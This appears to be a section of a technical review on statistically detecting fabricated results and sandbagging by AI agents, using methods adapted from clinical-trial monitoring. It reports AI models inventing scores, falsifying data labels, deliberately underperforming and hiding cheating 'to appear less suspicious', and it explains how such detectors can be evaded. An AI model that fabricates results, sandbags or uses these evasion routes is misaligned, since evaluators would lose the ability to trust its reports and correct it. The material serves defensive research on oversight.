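Huang and colleagues tried to detect invented results from the tables in finished papers, without code or raw data. They trained the classifier described earlier on papers by people and on papers that GPT-4o had written with invented results. Some of the classifier's features resemble the checks above. In GPT-4o's tables, the most common value made up 20% of the numbers on average, compared with 11% in tables by people, and 42% of columns rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, compared with 19%. Rows in tables by people were about twice as likely to contain a number that was the difference between two others, such as a reported improvement over a baseline.

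The table adds two measures to the AUROCs given earlier for new papers by GPT-4o and for papers by GPT-5.2, which supplied no training examples. The F1 score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is low if either is low.

| Measure | GPT-4o papers | GPT-5.2 papers |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.987 | 0.883 |
| F1 | 0.948 | 0.641 |
| Sensitivity at a false positive rate of about 5% | 93% | 22% |

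Despite an AUROC of 0.883, the classifier missed almost four in five of the GPT-5.2 papers at a strict threshold. Screening papers for misconduct requires a strict threshold because false accusations are harmful.

Much of the classifier's success seems to come from recognising how GPT-4o lays out a table rather than from detecting fabricated data. A version that used only the layout of the tables, such as the numbers of rows and columns, reached an AUROC of 0.963 on GPT-4o's papers. The mismatch between digits and labels, which Huang and colleagues present as their main signal, reached only 0.64 to 0.79 by itself.

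Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of a leading conference on language processing, and it flagged 17. All 17 could be false alarms, because they had set the threshold to flag about 5% of human-written papers, which would be about 73 papers here. They recommend using the detector only to choose papers for manual review.

### When the fabricator knows the tests

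For *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge*, Hanson interviewed researchers who have examined data made with GPT and who disagree about how much a fabricator's knowledge matters. Wilkinson said that every GPT dataset examined so far had been poor and would fail even modest scrutiny. He argued that most fabricators have little skill, and that people who don't know what real data look like cannot ask a model for the right features. Andrea Taloni, who worked on both ophthalmology studies, was more worried, because the 2023 dataset came from one simple prompt and a persistent fabricator could correct the flaws one by one.

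The 2025 results support Taloni on what is possible. Wilkinson's argument is about what fabricators usually do and assumes that a person has to supply the expertise. An AI agent that invents results may not need a person's help, since descriptions of these tests are public and a capable agent can run them on its own output. Nobody appears to have measured how often agents do this without instructions. The faults in the agents' reports described earlier, such as hard-coded scores with noise added, suggest that many don't check their output this way.

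A pass is more informative when fabricated data rarely pass. Suppose one dataset in ten is fabricated and honest datasets pass 95% of the time. If fabricators are careless and only 10% of their datasets pass, a pass lowers the probability of fabrication from 10% to about 1%. If they know the checks and 90% of their datasets pass, the probability falls only to 9.5%. A failed check can still be useful in the second case, because it may expose a fabricator's mistake.

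Evaluators can make fabrication harder by keeping the reference data private. GPT-4o matched only two of the 13 columns in the Seoul records without summary statistics, and 12 with them. An evaluator could likewise withhold other models' results on each question, so that an agent inventing its answers would have to guess which questions are hard. This protection weakens if developers use the check to train the agent, because the agent could then learn to pass it without learning to report honestly. Sandbagging detectors can also fail once a model adapts to them.

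## Comparing one source of data with all the others

Variance and correlation tests need an expected spread or correlation to compare the data with, but often nobody has measured one. When statisticians check one hospital in a trial, they estimate the expected value from the other hospitals' data. This works only if most of the other hospitals are honest, which is a riskier assumption when the sources are runs of one AI model.

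### The distance of one site from the rest

Average blood pressure differs between honest hospitals for two reasons. Each hospital happens to see different patients, and hospitals also have lasting differences, such as their region or equipment. Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014), in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*, separate the two with a mixed-effects model:

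yᵢⱼ = μ + γᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the measurement for patient j at site i, and μ is the overall average. The site's lasting difference from that average is γᵢ, which has a standard deviation of σ_c across sites. The patient's own difference is εᵢⱼ, with a standard deviation of σ_r. If site i has Nᵢ patients with an average of ȳᵢ, its standardised distance from the rest is

zᵢ = (ȳᵢ − μ) / √(σ_c² + σ_r² / Nᵢ)

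At the 5% level, the test flags a site whose distance is more than 1.96 in either direction.

In one trial, patients' average height was 171.35 cm, with a σ_c of 3.55 cm and a σ_r of 9.48 cm. A site whose 50 patients average 180 cm has a distance of 2.3, so the test flags it. If the site had only five patients, the distance would be 1.6 and the test would not flag it, because a few tall patients can easily raise a small site's average. A calculation that ignored lasting differences between sites would put the 50-patient site 6.5 standard errors from the average and would flag about half of all honest sites of that size.

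Desmet and colleagues applied the test to body temperatures from 218 centres. It flagged 10 of the 12 centres in one country and 2 of the other 206. The cause was a batch of badly calibrated thermometers. Routine checks had passed the readings because they were all within the permitted range. A visitor to one hospital could easily have missed such a small shift.

### One score from many p-values

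A fabricator may get the averages right and slip up somewhere else, so monitoring software runs many tests on each site. But an honest site that faces 838 tests will fail about 42 of them at the 5% level by chance. De Viron and colleagues therefore combine all the p-values into a Data Inconsistency Score. They start with a weighted geometric mean, P, in which closely related tests get less weight:

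log P = Σ wₖ log pₖ / Σ wₖ

They then use resampling to estimate how often honest data would give a mean this low. That probability, p, gives the score:

Data Inconsistency Score = −log₁₀(p)

A score of 1.3 corresponds to p = 0.05, and each extra point makes p ten times smaller. Suppose a site has four independent tests of equal weight, with p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.5 and 0.5. Their geometric mean is 0.1. Genuine data would give a mean that low 1.8% of the time, so the score is 1.7 and the software flags the site. The two low p-values would hardly change the score if they were among 800 ordinary results.

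### The ESPS2 data, 25 years later

In August 2020 the team received the full ESPS2 database without knowing where the fraud was, what form it took or how far it went. They ran 838 tests on each of the 60 centres. Of these, 337 concerned missing data and reporting rates, 319 concerned categories such as yes-or-no answers, and 167 concerned continuous measurements. Only two concerned correlations and two concerned weekend dates. Five centres scored above 1.3.

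| Centre | Patients | Score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.0 | Older patients with more diseases and more severe bleeding |
| #2013, the fraudulent centre | 438 | 4.1 | Very little variation, no minor side effects, many missing values |
| C | 15 | 1.6 | Unusual vital signs and laboratory results, two fatal strokes |
| D | 137 | 1.5 | More disabled patients at the start, incorrect use of the drugs |
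| E | 143 | 1.5 | Sicker patients, half of whom dropped out |

About three of 60 honest centres would score above 1.3 by chance alone, so the scores of C, D and E are unremarkable. The fraudulent centre's score is far too high to be explained by chance, but so is the score of Centre A, which had done nothing wrong.

The analysts then reran the analysis on earlier versions of the data to see how soon the software could have flagged the centre. The centre's score was 1.15 with 20% of its eventual data and 1.73 with 25%, which it had reached by May 1991. The original study team began its detailed assessment in June 1992, so the software might have flagged the centre 13 months earlier. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the analysts used the final, cleaned data, and errors in a live database could have hidden part of the pattern. Regular checks also give honest centres more chances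 to be flagged, and two further centres crossed the threshold at some of the earlier dates.

Four of the paper's seven authors worked for the software company CluePoints, and three held its stock. De Viron and colleagues note that van den Bor and colleagues also found the fraudulent centre with a simpler method that used only measurements from the start of the trial.

### Invented data planted in a real trial

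TransCelerate BioPharma, a non-profit set up by drug companies, ran a harder test. Specialists in chronic lung disease invented data for 43 patients, and the organisers inserted the data into the records of seven of the 178 sites in a real trial. A team of clinicians, statisticians and data managers examined standard deviations, correlations, repeated values, digit preference and outliers, then wrote a rule for flagging sites. They also tried the rule on reduced versions of the data.

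| Data | Sites flagged | Planted sites found |
|---|---|---|
| Full trial, 178 sites | 45 (25%) | 6 of 7 |
| Reduced version, 178 sites | 28 (16%) | 5 of 7 |
| About 60 sites | 19 (31%) | 5 of 7 |
| About 60 sites, reduced further | 11 (19%) | 3 of 7 |

The rule found six of the seven planted sites in the full trial, but it also flagged 39 honest ones. Each planted site had only about six invented patients, compared with 438 patients at the ESPS2 centre, so there was much less fabricated data to detect. The team also wrote its rule after seeing the test results for these data, so the rule might do worse on a new trial. In *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021) find it reassuring that clinicians took part in such experiments, but warn that planted data may not resemble real problems.

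### A comparison with FDA inspections

*Central site monitoring* (Lindblad, Manukyan and colleagues, 2014) compared central checks with the FDA's inspections. The FDA chose four applications for new drugs, two whose data it had judged unreliable after inspections and two whose data it had accepted. Statisticians at a research company, EMMES, knew there were two of each but not which were which. They rated 413 sites from "no concern" to "high concern" and correctly identified both unreliable applications.

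Inspectors had visited 21 of the sites and recommended rejecting the data from six. The statisticians had given five of these the highest rating. At the sixth, the problem was in the drug supply records, which the statisticians did not have. The lower ratings were much less informative, since at least five of the six sites where inspectors found nothing wrong got a "mild" or "moderate" rating. Inspectors did not visit most of the highly rated sites, so the false positive rate is unknown.

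The statisticians had planned to rely on formal tests of each site against the pooled data, but most sites had fewer than ten patients, so they decided mainly to inspect graphs. The rejected sites stood out for small standard deviations, too few side effects and unbalanced treatment groups. At one site, patients should have been twice as likely to get treatment A as treatment B, but nine patients in a row got B. Checking last digits mostly revealed sites that rounded blood pressure to the nearest 5 or 10, which the statisticians considered a minor training problem.

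Lindblad and colleagues doubt that any fixed algorithm would suit every trial. The comparison also provides little evidence about fabrication in particular, because the inspectors' findings included broken blinding, missing laboratory reports and disagreements with hospital records. The EMMES and FDA authors declared no conflicts of interest.

Cragg and colleagues reviewed 30 reports on ways to pick out problem sites, including both of these experiments. They concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough for wider adoption. A common weakness was that researchers did not know whether the unflagged sites were sound.

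### Four methods on simulated trials

In a simulation the researcher knows the true status of every site. Niangoran, Journot and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection*, simulated trials with ten centres of 50 patients each and shifted the average at one centre. In their basic set-up, a 10% shift equals one standard deviation of the genuine differences between centres. They had no competing interests and compared four methods:

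- A t-test compares the centre's average with the average of all other patients.
- A Bayesian mixture model divides the data into groups and treats the largest group as normal.
- The distance method compares the centre's squared deviations from the overall average with the variance of the whole trial.
- The mixed-effects model is the one from Desmet and colleagues.

| Method | Sensitivity, 10% shift | Sensitivity, 30% shift | False positive rate |
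|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 69% | 98% | 55% or more |
| Bayesian mixture | 61% | 87% | 55% or more |
| Distance | 24% | 83% | Under 10% |
| Mixed-effects model | 7% | 54% | Under 10% |

The t-test looks sensitive because it flags most centres, honest or not. It treats genuine differences between centres as problems, and with these variances an honest centre fails more than half the time. The mixed-effects model avoids most false alarms but reliably detects only large shifts. Its sensitivity reached 95% only when a centre's average was 50% too high, and Niangoran and colleagues point out that few measurement errors would change a centre's average weight that much. They recommend adding both of the more specific methods to ordinary monitoring.

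In *Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring*, Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues (2019) tested the Data Inconsistency Score by altering data from a Japanese stomach-cancer trial. The team that ran the software did not know which centres had altered data. The false positive rate stayed below 7% in every scenario, and sensitivity was satisfactory when only one or a few centres had altered data. Several of the researchers also worked for CluePoints.

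### What counts as a site

When each run of a single AI model counts as a site, all the sites have the same ability, so large differences between their results need explaining. In the mixed-effects model, σ_c is then the true spread between runs, and σ_r/√N is the sampling error within a run.

Honest analyses of the same data can differ widely. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and the same six questions. For the yearly change in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether the agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. An invented estimate two points from the truth would therefore stand out clearly among runs that used the same measure, but not in the whole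 group. An evaluator can add the choice of method to the statistical model as a known cause of differences, as Desmet and colleagues did with patients' repeated visits. This works less well when many small choices matter, as with market efficiency, where no single choice explained more than 17% of the variance.

The runs must also be isolated from each other. In trial runs without isolation, agents found and copied other agents' outputs. In a later stage of the experiment, the agents saw the five top-rated reports and their estimates moved much closer together, mostly through imitation. An invented result looks normal if other agents have copied it. The runs should also use the same prompt, since *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that giving an analyst agent a different persona shifts its conclusions.

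When each model counts as a site, the sites differ in ability, so comparing patterns makes more sense than comparing average scores. An evaluator can check whether a model's scores vary between runs as much as other models' scores do, and whether it scores low on the same tasks.

Workers, including humans, can also take the place of trial sites in these comparisons. People do not share an AI model's habits, so they make a more independent reference group, but honest agents may differ from them in harmless ways. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.11 between effect sizes from a language model's reanalyses of published studies and those from people's reanalyses. Gao and Xiao's agents also used a narrower range of methods than human teams had in an earlier study. A group of honest agents could therefore seem to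 vary too little compared with human analysts, and low variation is a common sign of fabrication by humans.

Cost is a further obstacle. The human study took 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work, whereas the 150 agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

### When many runs share a fault

Suppose honest runs of an agent have an average accuracy of 72%. Genuine differences between runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each run answers 200 fresh questions, which adds a sampling error of 3.2 points. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 3.2²), or about 3.8. If one run reports an invented score of 84%, its standardised distance from the average is 12/3.8 = 3.2. An honest run would score that far from the average, in either direction, only about 0.15% of the time.

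If other runs also invent scores around 84, those scores raise the average and widen the spread, so a score of 84 looks less and less unusual.

| Share of runs with invented scores | Average of all runs | Standardised distance of a run at 84 |
|---|---|---|
| One run among very many | 72.0 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 72.6 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 73.2 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 74.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 78.0 | 0.8 |

When half the runs have fabricated scores, a fabricated score of 84 is only 0.8 standard deviations above the average. A genuine score of 72 is just as far below it, so neither stands out. When nine runs in ten have fabricated scores, the genuine 72 is 2.1 standard deviations below the average, and the test flags it instead of the fabricated ones.

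A bigger lie does not always help the test. Let w be the share of runs with invented scores, and let δ be the gap between invented and honest scores in honest standard deviations. An invented score then has a typical distance of

z = (1 − w)δ / √(1 + w(1 − w)δ²)

As the gap grows, z levels off at √((1 − w)/w). That limit equals 1.96 when w is 20.65%, where Desmet and colleagues found a sudden change in their calculations. The test catches almost every lie that is big enough when w is below that share, but above it the test's sensitivity falls towards zero as the lies get bigger. This is the reason for the warning about 20% contamination. A stricter threshold lowers the critical share, to about 13% at the 1% significance level.

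The same formula explains why de Viron and colleagues recommend at least five sites. If four models are compared and one is dishonest, that model makes up 25% of the group, so its distance cannot reach 1.96 however extreme its results are.

Contamination can easily exceed 20% among runs of one model, because a task that leads one run to invent data may lead many others to do the same. In *Collider-Bench* (2026), agents had to reproduce particle-physics analyses, and an AI judge classed 6% of 364 runs as fabricated. That share would be tolerable in a reference group. But one small model, Haiku 4.5, produced more than half of the fabrications, and the strongest models produced none. The share among Haiku's own runs was therefore probably much higher than 6%, which would make them a poor reference group for checking another Haiku run.

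Shared habits hide sandbagging in the same way. A run sandbagged to a score of 60 stands out if the other runs score around 72, but not if they are all sandbagged too.

### Statistics that resist contamination

One remedy is to replace the average and standard deviation with statistics that extreme values affect less. Desmet and colleagues tried the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the median. With 30% contamination, the median method was far more sensitive than the standard method. With 2%, it was barely more sensitive and flagged more honest data. It also works only when the fabricated values are fairly far from the honest ones. In the example above, if 30% of runs invent scores around 84, a run at 84 has a standardised distance of 1.3 by the standard method and 1.5 by the median method, so neither flags it.

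Leaving each observation out of its own reference group worked no better than the standard method, because removing one invented score leaves the other invented scores in the group.

A graph of the scores may be more useful. If half the runs scored around 72 and half around 84, it would show two clusters, even though no single run is an outlier. The graph cannot show which cluster is genuine, and choosing the larger one, as the Bayesian mixture method does, gives the wrong answer when most runs invent their scores. Honest runs could also form two clusters if they used different methods, as happened in Gao and Xiao's experiment.

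### Errors that different models share

Adding other models to the reference group helps only if they go wrong in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. When two models on a leaderboard of 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

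*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts this kind of overlap into a number of independent sources. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The nine models in the study had a φ of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2. By the same formula, any number of further models with that correlation would bring the total to no more than 2.6.

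Choosing models from different families seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. With an error correlation of 0.36, that rate rises to 9.8%, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%. Results were similar in 15 open-weight models tested with probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With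 another type of probe, false agreement rose slightly.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. An evaluator could likewise ask two models whether an agent's log shows that method A beat method B, and separately whether it shows that B beat A. The check misses every case where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

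All this evidence concerns wrong answers and judgments. No published study appears to have measured whether different models invent similar results when an experiment fails. If they do, perhaps because they all expect a new method to beat the baseline by a few points, most results in a reference group could be wrong in the same direction even if they came from many models.

### Reference runs that someone has checked

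The safest reference group consists of runs that the evaluator knows to be genuine. The evaluator could rerun the agent's code, or use runs whose execution logs a person has checked from start to finish. The trusted runs must use the same tasks and settings as the suspect ones. With m trusted runs that have an average of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, the test for a new score x is

t = (x − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/m))

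The evaluator compares t with a t-distribution that has m − 1 degrees of freedom. In the running example, suppose the trusted runs average 72 with a standard deviation of 3.8. For a reported score of 84, the p-value is 0.11 with three trusted runs, 0.04 with five and 0.01 with ten. These p-values stay the same however many of the agent's other runs are invented, because the calculation doesn't use those runs. The evaluator can also test the average of all the reported scores. If half of a large number of runs report 84 and the rest average 72, the overall average of 78 will be clearly too high.

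Five or ten extra runs take little computation for a short task but a lot for one that lasts days. *SciCheck* uses a single reference run to check claims about training a neural network. The trainer must announce the settings in advance, and a verifier trains a separate model with the same settings. Software then compares statistics from each step of the two runs. Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mostly because of the reference run. The method rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs when combined with a spot-check that recomputes parts of the submitted run. A trusted reference solves the problem of shared faults, but the comparison alone can still miss a good imitation, as it did with the replayed statistics described earlier.

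An evaluator without trusted runs can compare a score with several imperfect reference groups, such as the agent's other runs, runs from different models and a few human results. A score that is unusual compared with all of these groups deserves attention first. If a score is unusual only among the agent's own runs, it may come from the one honest run, with the others fabricated or sandbagged.

### Innocent outliers

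Even with a perfect reference group, an outlier may have an innocent explanation, as Centre A did in ESPS2. In a heart trial that Desmet and colleagues analysed, two centres had unusual readings of the heart's electrical cycle, with p-values of around one in a million, because they too had a different mix of patients.

Trial teams treat a flag as the start of an inquiry. *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* describes how, in one commercial system, the study team reviews each flag and either closes it or investigates further. An inquiry into an agent would start with its method, its software and the version of the task it received, since an honest agent can get an extreme score by using a better algorithm or receiving easier questions.

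A faulty test setup can make an honest system look completely dishonest. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) compared a system meant to stop agents from claiming success falsely with two older systems. Both older systems at first appeared to fabricate 100% of the time, but no language model had run. The program that launched the agents passed them a setting they did not accept, so each attempt stopped within a second. The scripts hid the error and reported a normal finish, so when the grader found no solution, it recorded a fabrication. The developers found the fault only because a rate of exactly 100% looked too clean.

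## Below-chance scores and answer positions as signs of sandbagging

Comparing a model's runs with each other can't reveal sandbagging if the model holds back in every run. On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can instead compare the score with the score expected from guessing, which doesn't depend on other runs. To sandbag a question, the model has to pick a wrong option, and its picks across the test may show that it knew the right answers or kept choosing the same letter.

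### Evidence that models underperform on purpose

Recent models can sandbag when told to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with 400 multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge, in which GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when instructed to sandbag. On a set of programming tasks, Sol did not sandbag even when told to. OpenAI also found that Astra could usually keep its intent out of its written reasoning when asked to. The company concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably, which makes any trace in the answers themselves more valuable.

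There is much less evidence that models sandbag without being told to. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one possible case. The model had found the correct answers to a prediction task and used them unfairly. It could have submitted predictions with almost no error, but chose a worse set "so as to appear less suspicious". This is an odd example of sandbagging because the model was hiding its cheating rather than its ability.

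Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found another kind of deliberate bad work. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Apollo gave little weight to Astra's low rate because the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against confusing what a model can do with what it tends to do. In one experiment they review, a model was instructed to answer dangerous questions wrongly, so its wrong answers showed only that it could follow instructions. In another, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics did worse after learning that developers would not deploy it if it got more than half its answers right. Its lower score is closer to a choice, although the researchers supplied the motive. *In-Context Environments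 Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that some models wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag a programming task but then produced correct code, so a stated intention to sandbag does not always lead to a low score.

### Symptom validity testing

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss, for example to support an injury claim. In a symptom validity test, a patient might study 50 pictures and then be shown each one beside a new picture and asked to pick the old one. A patient who remembered nothing would guess and get about 25 right. Only about one guesser in 300 would get 15 or fewer. A patient who scores that low probably recognised many of the old pictures and chose the new ones on purpose.

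*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied this logic to language models. In people, a score far below chance is strong evidence of faking, but few fakers produce one. Someone who wants to seem forgetful can get 30 pictures right and stay above chance, so clinicians combine several tests.

### The binomial test and partial hiding

Suppose a model answers 500 questions with ten options each. If it guesses, the probability of x or fewer correct answers is

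P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(500, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9⁵⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to x

Guessing gives 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 6.7. A model that guesses has a 3.9% chance of getting 38 or fewer right and a 5.5% chance of getting 39 or fewer right. At the 5% level, the test therefore flags a model with 38 or fewer correct answers, which is an accuracy of 7.6% or lower.

A model can hide a great deal without falling that low. Let K be the share of answers it knows and h the share of those that it deliberately gets wrong. If it guesses on the other questions and each question has m options, its expected accuracy is

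A = K(1 − h) + (1 − K)/m

This is below the chance rate of 1/m only if h is greater than 1 − 1/m, however much the model knows. With ten options, the model must deliberately give wrong answers to more than 90% of the questions it can answer. With two options, as in the memory test, more than half is enough. The table shows a model that knows the answers to 250 of 500 ten-option questions.

| Known answers it deliberately misses | Expected score | Does the test flag it? |
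|---|---|---|
| None | 275 (55%) | No |
| Half | 150 (30%) | No |
| 90% | 50 (10%) | Rarely |
| All | 25 (5%) | Almost always |

OpenAI's questions had four options, so the drop from 84.8% to 68.9% means the models withheld about a fifth of the answers they knew. They would have had to withhold more than three-quarters of them to score below chance.

### Three small models told to underperform

Cacioli tested three small open-weight models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects: physics, law, psychology and economics. The prompt told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker, and to reply with a single letter. Because there were 12 combinations of model and subject, Cacioli set a strict threshold for each, equivalent to 29 or fewer correct answers.

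None of the 12 scores was below chance. The lowest was Llama's 15.6% in law, or 78 correct answers. Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to do badly and gave the same answer as before to 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama complied and missed 35% to 70% of the questions it had previously got right, but it did this mainly by choosing E or F, which made up 58% of its answers. When the correct answer to a physics question was E, the instruction raised Llama's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

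When a different prompt asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored between 2.4% and 12.0% and Phi between 3.0% and 8.4%. Cacioli writes that these scores would pass the strict threshold, but only the four lowest do, because each subject had only about 167 questions. Across all four subjects, however, both models were clearly below chance. They could avoid right answers, but the word "underperform" did not lead them to do so. Llama stayed above 10% even with the more specific prompt.

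### Stronger models below chance

Larger models can score far below chance. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 four-option questions at a set percentage of their ability.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
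| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | no result |

A score of 1.2% is three correct answers out of 250. To get so few, a model has to know nearly all the answers and avoid them.

The right comparison is not exactly 25%, because answer keys are seldom perfectly even. Let p_c be the share of questions whose correct answer is letter c, and q_c the share of the time that a model picks c without regard to the question. Its expected accuracy is

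A = Σ p_c q_c

The expected score from blind answering cannot be lower than the smallest p_c, which was 23.7% in this test, for the letter D. A model that always answered D would get about 59 of the 250 questions right, so an evaluator should run the binomial test against 23.7%. Claude's 22.4% is 56 correct, which is below that floor but could easily be due to chance. Gemini's 12.8% is 32 correct, and blind answering would produce a score that low less than once in 10,000 tests.

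Even a score far below chance does not prove intent. If a grading program reads the answer key shifted by one letter, an excellent model will score close to zero. The test can also miss sandbagging, because a model trying to look mediocre has no reason to score below chance. Both models did so because they were bad at hitting a target score, and a model that could aim for 50% would easily pass the test.

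### Response-position entropy

Llama's preference for E and F suggested another test, which looks at the letters a model picks instead of its score. Response-position entropy measures how evenly a model uses the available letters:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln k

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at position i, and k is the number of options. H is 1 if the model uses every letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. With ten options, 10^H is the number of equally used letters that would have the same entropy.

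*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a second experiment with the same three models and the same 2,000 questions. When told to underperform, Llama's entropy fell from 0.972 to 0.681, equivalent to a drop from 9.4 equally used letters to 4.8. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, still twice the chance rate, so the below-chance test would have missed the sandbagging. Qwen and Phi again barely complied. Their entropy stayed above 0.97, and their accuracy fell by no more than 2.5 points.

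### Rotating the options

Llama might have chosen E so often because the most tempting wrong answers were there. To check, Cacioli shifted each question's ten options by one to nine places, moving those at the end back to the start. Llama's answers should move with the options if it was choosing by content, and stay on the same letters if it was choosing by position.

Before running the experiment, Cacioli registered a rule for deciding between these explanations. Concluding that Llama chose by position required, among other things, that it give the same letter before and after rotation on more than half of the questions. Llama did so on 37.3%. Its answer followed the content on 19.7%, and followed neither the letter nor the content on the other 43.0%. Under the registered rule, the result was ambiguous.

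The totals for each letter were much clearer, and they barely changed after rotation. E went from 51.2% of answers to 49.9%, F from 17.2% to 17.5%, and G from 12.1% to 12.8%. After rotation, Llama got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

The two results are compatible because the 50% rule was based on a rigid habit of choosing by position. If Llama had ignored the questions and drawn each answer at random from its overall distribution of letters, two draws would give the same letter only about 31% of the time, so even a model that chose purely by position could fail the rule. Random draws would also follow the content about 8% of the time, well below the observed 19.7%. Llama therefore seems to have strongly preferred certain positions while still taking some account of the questions.

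### Other instructions and false alarms

The strength of the signal depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026) tried six instructions on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test flagged a model if its entropy was below 0.90 and one letter made up more than 40% of its answers.

| Instruction | Entropy, Llama-3-8B | Entropy, Llama-3.1-8B |
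|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.971 | 0.983 |
| Vague adversarial instruction | 0.922 | 0.921 |
| Sandbag | 0.696 | 0.597 |
| Imitate a less capable model | 0.530 | 0.502 |
| Invert the answer | 0.859 | 0.836 |
| Find the right answer, then avoid it | 0.006 | 0.202 |
| Pick the least likely answer | 0.803 | 0.621 |

Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of model and adversarial instruction, but the test flagged only seven. It missed both models under the vague instruction, which lowered their accuracy by about eight points.

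When told to find the right answer and then avoid it, Llama-3-8B answered "I" on 99.9% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 87.4%, and their accuracy was close to chance. Both models also answered "I" every time a prompt specified the answer format but contained no question. They probably couldn't carry out the two steps and fell back on a default letter.

That default could cause false alarms, because an honest model whose questions failed to load could look like an extreme sandbagger. Cacioli checked two models with two harmless prompts, one asking for any option and the other pairing real options with a nonsense question. The test flagged neither model on either prompt, but zero false alarms in four trials is compatible with a true false positive rate of about 50%, so the rate remains essentially unknown. Short tests add to the problem, because even perfectly random answers to 20 ten-option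 questions have an average entropy of about 0.9.

All three of Cacioli's experiments used small models that replied with a single letter and no reasoning. Only Llama models showed a large shift in answer positions, and they did because the prompt told them to fail. The results provide little evidence about a large model that decides to sandbag on its own and has time to plan its answers.

### The parallel with digit preference

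An evaluator can test the counts of ten answer letters with the same chi-square formula used for ten terminal digits. Llama's preference for E was far stronger than any digit preference discussed earlier, so the usual minimum of 50 values would be ample to detect it. The expected counts should come from the model's honest answers to similar questions, because an accurate model's answers will follow the answer key.

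Both tests detect patterns in an agent's answers, so an agent that can run code could defeat them by using a random-number generator to decide which questions to miss and which wrong options to pick. Its answers would then be spread almost evenly across the answer positions, and it could choose any score.

Gan and colleagues show other ways a model's preference for one letter might weaken. They trained a small Qwen model to imitate a weaker one, with a setting that controlled how far its score fell. At the lowest scores, 97% of its new errors were on D. Two Llama models trained in the same way favoured A. At a milder setting, where the Qwen model scored about as well as the one it imitated, it chose its most common letter 46% of the time, compared with about 27% for the weaker model. The entropy of its answers was about 0.91, just too high for Cacioli's test to flag.

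Most of the preference came from a nearly constant boost to the letter D. When the researchers subtracted that boost, the share of D answers fell from 70% to 13%. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 73.2% but was still well below the original 89.4%. Someone who knew about the test could therefore remove most of the evidence and keep much of the underperformance.

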